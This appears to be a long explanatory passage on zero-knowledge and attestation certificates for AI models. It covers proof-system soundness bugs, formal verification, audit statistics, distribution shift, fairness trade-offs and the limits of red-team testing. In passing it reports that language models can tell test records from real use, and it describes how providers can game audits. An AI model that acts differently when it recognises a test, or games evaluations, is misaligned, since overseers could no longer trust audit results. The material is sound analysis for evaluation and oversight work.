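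Suppose the insurer wants to prove that its model would approve every claim within a certain distance of a customer's. The model approves scores of at least 0.7, and the score is the sum of two parts. In this region both parts can fall to 0.346 at once, so the lowest score is 0.692 and the model would deny some of the claims. But if the proof system multiplies each part by 100 and rounds to the nearest integer, each becomes 35 and the total is 70, which meets the scaled threshold, so the insurer gets a valid certificate for a false statement.

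Rounding errors can make certificates for neural networks unsound even in ordinary software, and the coarser numbers inside a zero-knowledge proof make the errors larger. *Azkaban* (Baluta et al., 2026) found that earlier certification systems did not account for this problem. The finding affects published research protocols, including ones that certify fairness.

They fix this with sound interval analysis, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. In the example, 0.346 becomes the range from 34 to 35, and the sum becomes the range from 68 to 70. The lower end is below 70, so the insurer gets no certificate. Every later operation has to preserve the guarantee. If one number lies between 2 and 3 and another between −1 and 4, their product lies between −3 and 12, and the system carries that range forward. The method will not certify a model that lacks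 the property, but the ranges can become wider than necessary, so it may fail to certify a model that has it.

Azkaban, the sound version, is also faster and handles much larger networks than the best earlier protocol for individual fairness, the kind of guarantee that FairProof gives. It cuts total proving time by a factor of up to about 100.

*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes a second use for interval analysis. If the ranges show that a number must always lie within its limits, the proof doesn't need a separate check for those limits. The analysis has to allow for numbers that wrap around modulo a prime, because removing a necessary check, such as the limit on the remainder in the toy layer above, would let a prover cheat.

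Zhong and colleagues proved guarantees over regions for networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, in about 5 minutes each. Their system, PANDA, encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. Finding good lines takes a long search, but the prover runs the search outside the proof and proves only that the lines enclose the function. A mistake in the search might weaken the guarantee, but the check inside the proof should stop it from making the guarantee false.

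### The software

A correct protocol can still have a faulty implementation. OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, so developers don't have to write the equations by hand. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reported a critical soundness bug in one of OpenVM's libraries.

The library checks pairings, which are operations on elliptic curves. Many verifiers decide whether a proof or signature is valid by testing a single equation between pairings. The bug let a dishonest prover make any such equation appear true. OpenVM's own proving system was sound, so the bug affected only programs that used the library. If the insurer had used one of those programs to combine its 10,000 test proofs into one certificate, the certificate could have included a forged proof without anyone noticing.

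Chaliasos and Pham had first scanned the code with general-purpose AI models, which labelled several findings as serious, but none was exploitable. A specialised AI auditor then found the bug in a scan that took more than nine and a half hours, and people confirmed it. The OpenVM team fixed the library in version 1.6.0. As far as Chaliasos and Pham know, all partners building on OpenVM have upgraded.

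Two pieces of code can each be provably secure and still be insecure in combination, because one relies on a condition that the other never checks. Such bugs are hard to find because an auditor who reads the pieces separately will miss them.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification replaces some of this reading with mathematical proof. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. One reason, Constantin reports, is that Claude helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

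FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. One, written in C++, is meant for daily use. The other, written in Lean, is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Pogorelec reports that the two programs agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence that the C++ program is correct, but an attacker would look for a forged proof unlike any in the tests.

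The prover was not formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, so customers need not worry that such a bug will lead them to accept one. The provider faces more risk, since a faulty prover might fail to prove true answers or leak information about the weights.

The team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare them by hand, and there is a lot to compare. 杨 reports that the protocol paper has 114 pages and that Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the repository, or nearly 400 MB. Lean checks the proofs, but people have to read the definitions and theorems to see whether they express what the team meant.

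A small error in how a theorem is stated can make it false or too weak to be useful. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. An error that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. If FlashProve's soundness theorem established only that suitable weights exist, and not that the prover knows them, it could be true without protecting anyone.

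Mismatches of this sort are common in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) also points out that Lean can confirm a theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper, which leaves the written argument unchecked. Someone who studies FlashProve's paper may therefore not be studying the protocol that Lean verified.

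Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, had a soundness bug in 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a separate flaw, outside the kernel, that made a nonsensical proof appear correct in Lean versions up to 4.33.1. The next version includes a fix.

Other projects have brought formal verification closer to the code that runs. Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025) describes how engineers extracted the equations used by SP1, another zero-knowledge virtual machine, and proved in Lean that they matched their specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has since proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The processor executes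 compiled code, so these proofs also cover mistakes the compiler introduces.

Formal verification and ordinary auditing can also work together. Before the Miden virtual machine launched, auditors built several tools to check it, including a Lean model. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, reports that the work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. Using the tools, the auditors also found a flaw that would have let a dishonest prover forge signatures and steal funds.

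None of these methods can show that the mathematical assumptions hold. The company Succinct used Claude to formalise thirty pages of new arguments about its proof system. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal calls the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for peer review. If someone breaks the proof system's hash function, the theorems will still be correct, but they will no longer protect against false certificates.

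### The chip and its keys

In 2025, researchers with physical access to current Intel and AMD machines extracted the keys that sign attestations. Their attack, TEE.fail, also defeated attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories but consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand. According to SC Media, neither company intends to issue mitigations.

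The verifier therefore has to arrange its own protection. Someone who steals the signing key can sign a record of a program that never ran, and the signature will look genuine. A fresh random number doesn't help, because the thief can sign that too. If the insurer keeps the machine in its own building, the regulator would need locks, cameras or inspections to make the attestation credible. Renting a machine from a cloud company with no stake in the result is simpler, but the regulator then has to trust that company's staff and the security of its premises.

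### Preparing for failures

According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the warnings of December 2026 made agility, "not faith in any single algorithm", the measure of readiness. For certificates, this means planning for when one of their assumptions fails.

A regulator could require two certificates for an important claim, made with different proof systems or with chips from different makers. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the insurer could exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both systems have one is 0.25%, but systems that share a library or a hash function can fail together. The regulator has to insist on both certificates, because accepting either one alone would let the insurer choose the weaker system. The second certificate adds cost, and with zero-knowledge proofs it could double the computation.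 Running two independent verifiers on the same proof is much cheaper, but protects only against bugs in the verifiers.

Public code lets people outside the company look for flaws, as Chaliasos and Pham did with OpenVM. Attackers can also read the code and have similar AI tools, so publishing it helps most when someone is paid to look for flaws and the developers fix them quickly.

The regulator also needs a way to withdraw certificates. Each one should record the proof system, the software version and, for an attestation, the chip and its firmware. When someone reports a flaw, the regulator can then identify the affected certificates and ask for new ones. A withdrawn certificate is no longer good evidence, but its withdrawal doesn't mean that the insurer cheated. The insurer can usually replace a zero-knowledge proof if it has kept the weights and the data. An attestation is harder to replace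 because it records an event. The insurer can run the same software again on a sound machine, but the new record won't show what happened the first time.

A commitment needs replacing before its hash function becomes weak. If the function behind the insurer's January commitment weakened, the insurer might be able to open that commitment to a different model. While the old function is still sound, the insurer can publish a second commitment using another function and prove that both contain the same weights. Later certificates can then refer to the new commitment and still be linked to the model the regulator tested in January.

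## Does a certified test result hold for new cases?

Suppose all the assumptions in the previous section hold, and the insurer proves that its model disagrees with doctors in at most 5% of 10,000 past cases. The regulator still has to keep two statements apart:

- The model disagrees with doctors in at most 5% of the cases in this audit dataset.
- The model would disagree with doctors in at most 5% of cases across the population from which the dataset came, such as all the claims that the insurer's customers make.

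Soundness rules out a false result only for the list of cases in the proof's public statement. The regulator mostly cares whether the result holds for cases not on the list, because the customers it wants to protect will submit new claims.

A model's certified accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on new cases. Luck and colleagues found that a provider that knew the test data beforehand could certify over 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same population. Adding a proof of training does not close this gap.

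Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They included three of the six because the schemes' designers suggest testing on public datasets and don't make clear whether the provider must commit to its model first. One of the six has no cryptographic proof that the reported decisions came from the model. The other five use zero-knowledge proofs. Luck and colleagues suggest that these may guarantee less than an audit needs, not that the proofs are technically broken.

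Three schemes held up, but even they certify only the cases they have checked. FairProof certifies each customer's own case, and OATH can fall back on decisions about real customers. The third is a 2022 protocol by Kang and colleagues, in which the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test. Both sides also pay a deposit, which the provider loses if it can't prove the accuracy it claimed.

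### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues propose a protocol that supports the second statement as well. They call it commit-sample-prove:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws *n* fresh cases at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on those cases is within an agreed limit.

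*zkLLMPoT* uses the same order for language models, but it certifies only the model's result on the auditor's texts. Luck and colleagues also prove what their test result implies about the population.

Their argument treats the audit like an opinion poll. The model's true error is the probability that it disagrees with doctors on a random case from the population. Once the insurer has committed to the model, that probability is fixed, and each case the auditor draws has the same chance of being a disagreement. The error rate in a large sample will therefore usually be close to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often the two differ by a margin *d* or more:

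P(|sample error − true error| ≥ *d*) ≤ 2exp(−2*nd*²)

This works only if the sample is independent of the model, which is why the commitment has to come first.

The regulator chooses a target error *t* and accepts any model whose sample error is at most *t* + *d*. A model whose true error is at most *t* will then pass, except with probability at most 2exp(−2*nd*²). The same bound applies to the chance that a model whose true error is above *t* + 2*d* passes. A model whose true error is between *t* and *t* + 2*d* may pass or fail.

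With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, 2*nd*² is 8, and 2exp(−8) is about 0.00067, or one in 1,500. If *t* is 5%, the regulator accepts a sample error of up to 7% and concludes that the true error is at most 9%. To conclude that the true error is at most 5%, the regulator would have to set *t* at 1% and accept a sample error of no more than 3%. The insurer's model from the earlier example, with 430 disagreements in 10,000 cases (4.3%), would fail at that stricter limit.

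The one in 1,500 figure means that a model with a true error above 9% would pass such an audit at most once in about 1,500 tries. It describes the audit, so the regulator cannot conclude from it that this particular model has a 99.93% chance of being good enough. The figure does not include the small chance that the insurer forges the proof.

| Fresh cases | Margin *d* | Chance that a model worse than *t* + 2*d* passes |
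|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 percentage points | At most 0.5% |
| 2,500 | 2 points | At most 27% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | At most 0.067% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | At most 27% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | At most 0.067% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. At FlashProve's speed, 40,000 proofs would occupy one GPU for more than four days. Checking 300 proofs would probably catch a provider substituting 1% of its answers, because a single substitute is enough to expose cheating. But 300 are far too few to measure an error rate precisely, because even without substitution the model makes mistakes, and the auditor has to estimate how many.

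Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so it is cautious when errors are rare. An exact calculation gives a model with a true error rate of 5% about a 0.06% chance of making 430 or fewer errors on 10,000 fresh cases. A regulator that had set its limit at 430 in advance could therefore accept the insurer's model and conclude that its true error rate is at most 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the regulator would need about 82,000 cases to reach the same conclusion.

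Both calculations assume that the cases are drawn independently. If the 10,000 claims came from only 500 patients, mistakes on the same patient's claims would tend to occur together, and the sample would be less informative than 10,000 independent claims. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that each case adds a limited amount to the result. A disagreement adds either 0 or 1, but the loss that *zkLLMPoT* measures by default has no upper limit, so an auditor would have to cap it before using this bound.

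Luck and colleagues give a similar guarantee for the demographic parity gap, which depends mostly on the number of people sampled from the smaller group. With 4,000 men in the sample, the probability that the men's approval rate alone is off by two points or more could be as high as 8%, and any error in the women's rate also affects the gap. They give no such guarantee for differentially private training, because the provider supplies the training data and the auditor has nothing to sample.

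Because the insurer holds all the past claims, the regulator may have to wait for cases that the insurer hasn't seen. If the insurer commits to its model on 5 January, the regulator can sample claims that customers submit in February and ask doctors for verdicts on them. The insurer can't have trained the committed model on those claims because they didn't exist yet. It could still add invented claims to the list, as in the visa lottery, so the regulator has to check that the sampled patients are real.

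### Why audit data wear out

A zero-knowledge audit reveals its test cases to the provider, so if the auditor reused them for the next model, the proof would be valid but would no longer guarantee anything about the population. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses public test data or reuses data the provider has largely seen. Replacing some of the cases may not be enough, because in some of their experiments a provider that knew only part of the dataset could still pass.

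They suggest three ways of dealing with this. The auditor can keep gathering fresh data, audit continuously on real customers' cases, or hide the test data with secure multi-party computation, which calculates a joint result without either side revealing its inputs. An enclave, as in the Google DeepMind pilot, can also hide the questions. Fresh data take a lot of work to collect when people have to supply the answers. If a doctor needs ten minutes per claim, 10,000 verdicts take about 1,700 hours.

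Hidden test data stay reliable for longer, but they also become less reliable with repeated use, because every result reveals something about them. Suppose the insurer trains 100 models, each with a true error of 5%, and an enclave tests all of them on the same 10,000 hidden cases. If the models make unrelated mistakes, the lowest measured error will typically be about 4.5%. The insurer can publish that result, even though the model that achieved it is no better than the other 99.

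The bound has to allow for such attempts. If a bad model has at most a 0.067% chance of passing one audit, the chance that at least one of *k* bad models passes is at most

*k* × 2exp(−2*nd*²)

The auditor can restore the original confidence with a larger sample:

| Attempts | Chance that a bad model passes, with 10,000 cases per attempt | Cases per attempt needed to keep the total at 0.067% |
|---|---|---|
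| 1 | At most 0.067% | 10,000 |
| 10 | At most 0.67% | 12,900 |
| 100 | At most 6.7% | 15,800 |
| 1,000 | At most 67% | 18,600 |

Allowing for a thousand attempts requires less than twice as many cases per test as allowing for one. These figures apply if the auditor draws a new sample for each test, or reuses a hidden dataset and the insurer learns only whether each model passed and stops at the first pass. Reuse doesn't change the figures in that case because every result before the first pass is "fail", so the insurer could have planned the whole sequence of models before the first test.

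An exact score reveals much more. A test with 10,000 cases has 10,001 possible scores, and the insurer could prepare a different second model for each. The bound has to cover all of those models, and 10,001 × 0.00067 is about 6.7. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing about the second model. If the enclave rounded scores to whole percentage points, only 101 scores would be possible, and the bound for the second model would be about 7%. By the third model it would again be useless. These are worst cases, and a developer that made little use of its earlier scores might not have gained much. But the auditor usually can't tell how the developer chose its next model.

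The auditor must also know how many attempts the insurer made. An insurer that can practise on a public dataset may make thousands of attempts without telling anyone. It could also hire five auditors and publish only the result it liked. To prevent this, auditors could record every commitment in a shared public log before drawing a sample, and publish failures as well as passes.

AI companies don't generally report their attempts this way. Fortune (2026) describes re-running evaluations under different conditions to get the best score as a known industry practice. In the same article, two Stanford researchers criticised OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-6 Astra model for omitting even the number of questions in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a margin of error.

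### When the population changes

Commit-sample-prove supports a conclusion about new cases only if they come from the population that the auditor sampled. A model for predicting sepsis shows what can happen when they don't. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, a US hospital software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert.

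Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on close to 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would need to examine about eight patients to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

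The results differed partly because the patients changed and partly because Epic and the Michigan team measured sepsis differently. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

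Later studies found that the model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 cases and calculated an overall AUROC of 0.65. It estimated that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Testing more patients at one hospital would not have shown how well the model worked at another.

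The population can also change within a hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, yet the number of alerts rose by 43%. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

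The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker. But a commitment to the model's weights would have shown no change, and every proof of inference would have stayed valid.

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which used a different definition of sepsis and could be tuned to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at all four. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had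 sepsis. The researchers advise every health system to test the model on its own patients. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

The insurer's population could change in similar ways. It might start selling policies in another state, or doctors might begin prescribing an expensive new drug. The insurer's own decisions can also change the claims, if clinics learn which wording gets a bill approved. Suppose the model's true error is 5% on familiar claims, but 10% of next year's claims are of a new kind, on which it is wrong 40% of the time. Its overall error will be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. If it got every new claim wrong, the error would be 14.5%. The regulator can calculate this worst case for any share of new claims, but it can't determine from this year's sample what that share will be.

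The regulator could repeat the audit with a new sample every few months. Each result would describe recent claims, but a sudden change could still do damage before the next audit. The share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled in about three weeks, so quarterly audits could easily have missed the start of that rise.

Test cases may also differ from real ones in ways a model can detect. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 language models could tell records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. The study did not measure whether the models behave differently when they recognise a test. An auditor can make recognition harder by drawing test cases from real claims and submitting them in the same format and through the same software as any other claim.

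## How far is a certified statistic from harm to people?

Suppose the insurer's certificate is true, and the regulator sampled well enough to conclude that the model disagrees with doctors on at most 5% of all customers' claims. The regulator wants to protect patients, but a disagreement with a doctor does not in itself hurt anyone. The disagreement rate may be the wrong thing to measure, or a different measure may lead to the opposite conclusion. The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test, and the effect on a patient depends on what people do with the model's answer.

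### When the measure misses its target

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a case in health care where the two differed. US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

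The team studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race as an input. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. With a suitable proof system, the manufacturer could have truthfully certified both that the predictions were about equally accurate and that race was not an input.

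But the hospital was using cost as a stand-in for need, and it wanted to find the patients who needed the most help. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately would understate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and lower trust in the health system as likely reasons for the lower costs. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

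The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to change the algorithm's target to a mixture of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

The researchers could find the problem because they had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, its objective, and the patients' later health records. A certificate about cost predictions would have given them none of these. With a system like ZkAudit, an auditor could investigate a new question later, but only using data that the developer had committed to, which might not include laboratory results or diagnoses.

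*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared this algorithm, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is true of a check that compares predicted costs with the use of care, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing predicted costs with illness, separately for each race. So a regulator has to decide what the score is meant to represent before anyone can test whether it does.

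The insurer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it has doctors' verdicts for only a few of its old claims, so it counts a denial as correct if the customer never appealed. Some customers are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can. The insurer could prove that its model was 95% accurate by this measure, even though the measure counts the denials that harmed patients most as correct.

Many tests of language models have weak links of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Each benchmark turns a phenomenon, such as reasoning or harmlessness, into a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. The reviewers found that:

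- 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested;
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks;
- 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether those are any better.

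One of its examples uses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A developer could certify the score, but it would mislead a customer who took it as a measure of general mathematical ability.

Certificates may also affect which measures developers choose. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where a program compares each answer with a fixed correct one. Only 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching is easy to include in a proof, while a human rating can enter only as an input that someone signed. If regulators reward certified results, developers will have reason to prefer measures a program can score, even where a person's judgment would measure the target more accurately.

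### Fairness measures that conflict

Suppose the regulator has solved that problem and knows which claims are valid. Half of the claims from group A are valid, but only 20% of those from group B are. The insurer reports the model's precision, which is the share of approved claims that are valid, and its true-positive rate, which is the share of valid claims that it approves. Both are 80% in both groups, so the insurer says it treats the groups equally.

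| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 500 | 200 |
| Valid claims approved | 400 | 160 |
| Invalid claims approved | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (share of invalid claims approved) | 20% | 5% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 20% | 5% |

Customers in group B could object that an invalid claim from group A is four times as likely to be approved as one from their own group, while customers in group A could object that their denials are four times as likely to be wrong as group B's. The demographic parity gap is 30 percentage points. The insurer could certify every figure in the table, so each group could cite a valid certificate to support its objection.

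A better model would not necessarily end the dispute. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures are tied together by an equation. If *p* is the share of a group's claims that are valid, then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Two groups with the same precision and true-positive rate but different values of *p* must have different false-positive rates, unless the model approves no invalid claims or no valid ones. The insurer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 80% only by cutting the true-positive rate to 20%, which means denying 400 of the group's 500 valid claims. It could instead raise group B's false-positive rate to 20%, but then half of the claims it approved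 for that group would be invalid.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Using data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found that each side was right about its own measure. The reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White ones, so, by the equation, the score could not satisfy both sides.

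Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions that all sound fair:

- Calibration: in each group, 70% of the claims that score 0.7 are valid, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for valid claims: valid claims get the same average score in both groups.
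- Balance for invalid claims: invalid claims get the same average score in both groups.

The insurer's two groups show why these conflict. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of valid claims, which is 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Let *v* be the average score of valid claims and *w* the average score of invalid ones. If both are the same in the two groups, then

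0.5*v* + 0.5*w* = 0.5

0.2*v* + 0.8*w* = 0.2

The only solution is *v* = 1 and *w* = 0, so the model would have to recognise every valid claim with certainty. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if both groups have the same share of valid claims. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because if a model nearly meets all three, either it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares. The result also applies to human decision-makers. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

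Choosing a fairness measure is therefore a value judgment that no proof can settle. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Some certification systems have this judgment built in. Luck and colleagues point out that OATH compares groups while FairProof compares similar individuals, so choosing between them also means choosing an idea of fairness.

Other systems leave the choice of measure open. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) used one design to certify two measures of the same lending model on 32,768 real US mortgage applications: the demographic parity gap and the calibration error (how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes). Each certificate took 32 proofs of a few seconds each. With proofs this fast, a lender could calculate a dozen measures in private and certify only the ones that looked good, unless the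 regulator named the measure in advance.

The regulator also has to set the limit. Uddin and colleagues warn that a limit that is too loose gives false assurance backed by a cryptographic proof. Their experiment shows that the data need checking too. A placeholder code that looked like an extreme value had distorted the fairness figure, and they traced the problem only because it also disrupted the proving. A less extreme error could easily have ended up in a valid certificate.

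### Failures too rare for the test

An overall error rate does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose 500 of the insurer's 10,000 test claims are for one uncommon disease. If the model gets 400 of those wrong and only 30 of the rest, its overall error rate is the same 4.3% as before, but it is wrong on 80% of the claims for that disease. The rate also does not reflect how serious each error is, since a wrongly denied bandage and a wrongly denied heart operation each count as one error.

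Failures that are both severe and rare may not appear in the test. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 10 million questions a day. An auditor asks it 10,000 questions drawn at random from real use, and it gives no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. At that rate, the chatbot would give 3,000 dangerous answers a day.

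If nobody in a trial of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower than this limit, or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the rule to assign frequencies can make some side effects look more common than they are.

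*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. The table shows how many tests a model with a given failure rate must face before its chance of passing them all falls below 5%.

| True failure rate | Tests needed | Failures a day in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
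| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100 |

Kaur stresses that a clean result is strong evidence against common failures. A model that fails once in 100 times has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 tests. But a model that fails once in 10,000 times has a 36.8% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and at that rate the chatbot would still fail 1,000 times a day.

With FlashProve, one GPU could prove 300,000 replies of 300 tokens each in about 27 days. People would need 5,000 hours to judge whether those replies are dangerous, at one minute per reply.

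Benchmark authors often write several versions of one question. An auditor learns less from these than from the same number of independent questions, just as with several claims from one patient. By Kaur's formula, if the questions come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 10,000 questions provide only as much information as about 5,300 independent ones. The ceiling then rises to nearly 6 in 10,000.

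For very rare failures, Kaur recommends better attacks over more tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Suppose also that an unsafe model fails on one random question in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. An auditor would then need about 4,400 random questions without a failure to shift the odds as much. An enclave could attest that the attack took place and failed, but evaluators would have to measure the team's actual success rates on models whose safety they already know.

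The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures under three definitions by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. The narrowest definition counts only harmful answers. The next adds cases where the model did not refuse, and the broadest also includes gibberish. In the paper's tests, the open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but did not refuse 14.1% of the time. Which of the two looks worse could therefore depend on the definition. The paper also finds that models with similar benchmark scores may differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures in use.

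### From the model's answer to the patient

A dangerous or mistaken answer harms a patient only if it changes what happens to them. Suppose the insurer's model wrongly denies 20,000 claims a year. If customers appeal half of these denials and the insurer reverses 80% of those, 12,000 wrong denials stand. If a longer appeal form cuts appeals to one in ten, 18,400 stand. The model, its error rate and its certificates are the same in both cases.

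Staff incentives matter in the same way. If the insurer pays its reviewers by the number of cases they close, they may approve the model's denials without opening the files. The model's tools matter too. If it only drafts recommendations, someone has time to catch a mistake, but if it can cancel a pharmacy payment, a patient may be left without medicine the same day.

Chouldechova shows how using a risk score turns a gap in error rates into a gap in outcomes. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence and, among people who would not reoffend, those in one group are 20 percentage points more likely than those in another to get that rating. They will then serve 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months longer on average. But some US agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support. There the same gap, with an identical certificate, would bring the group more help.

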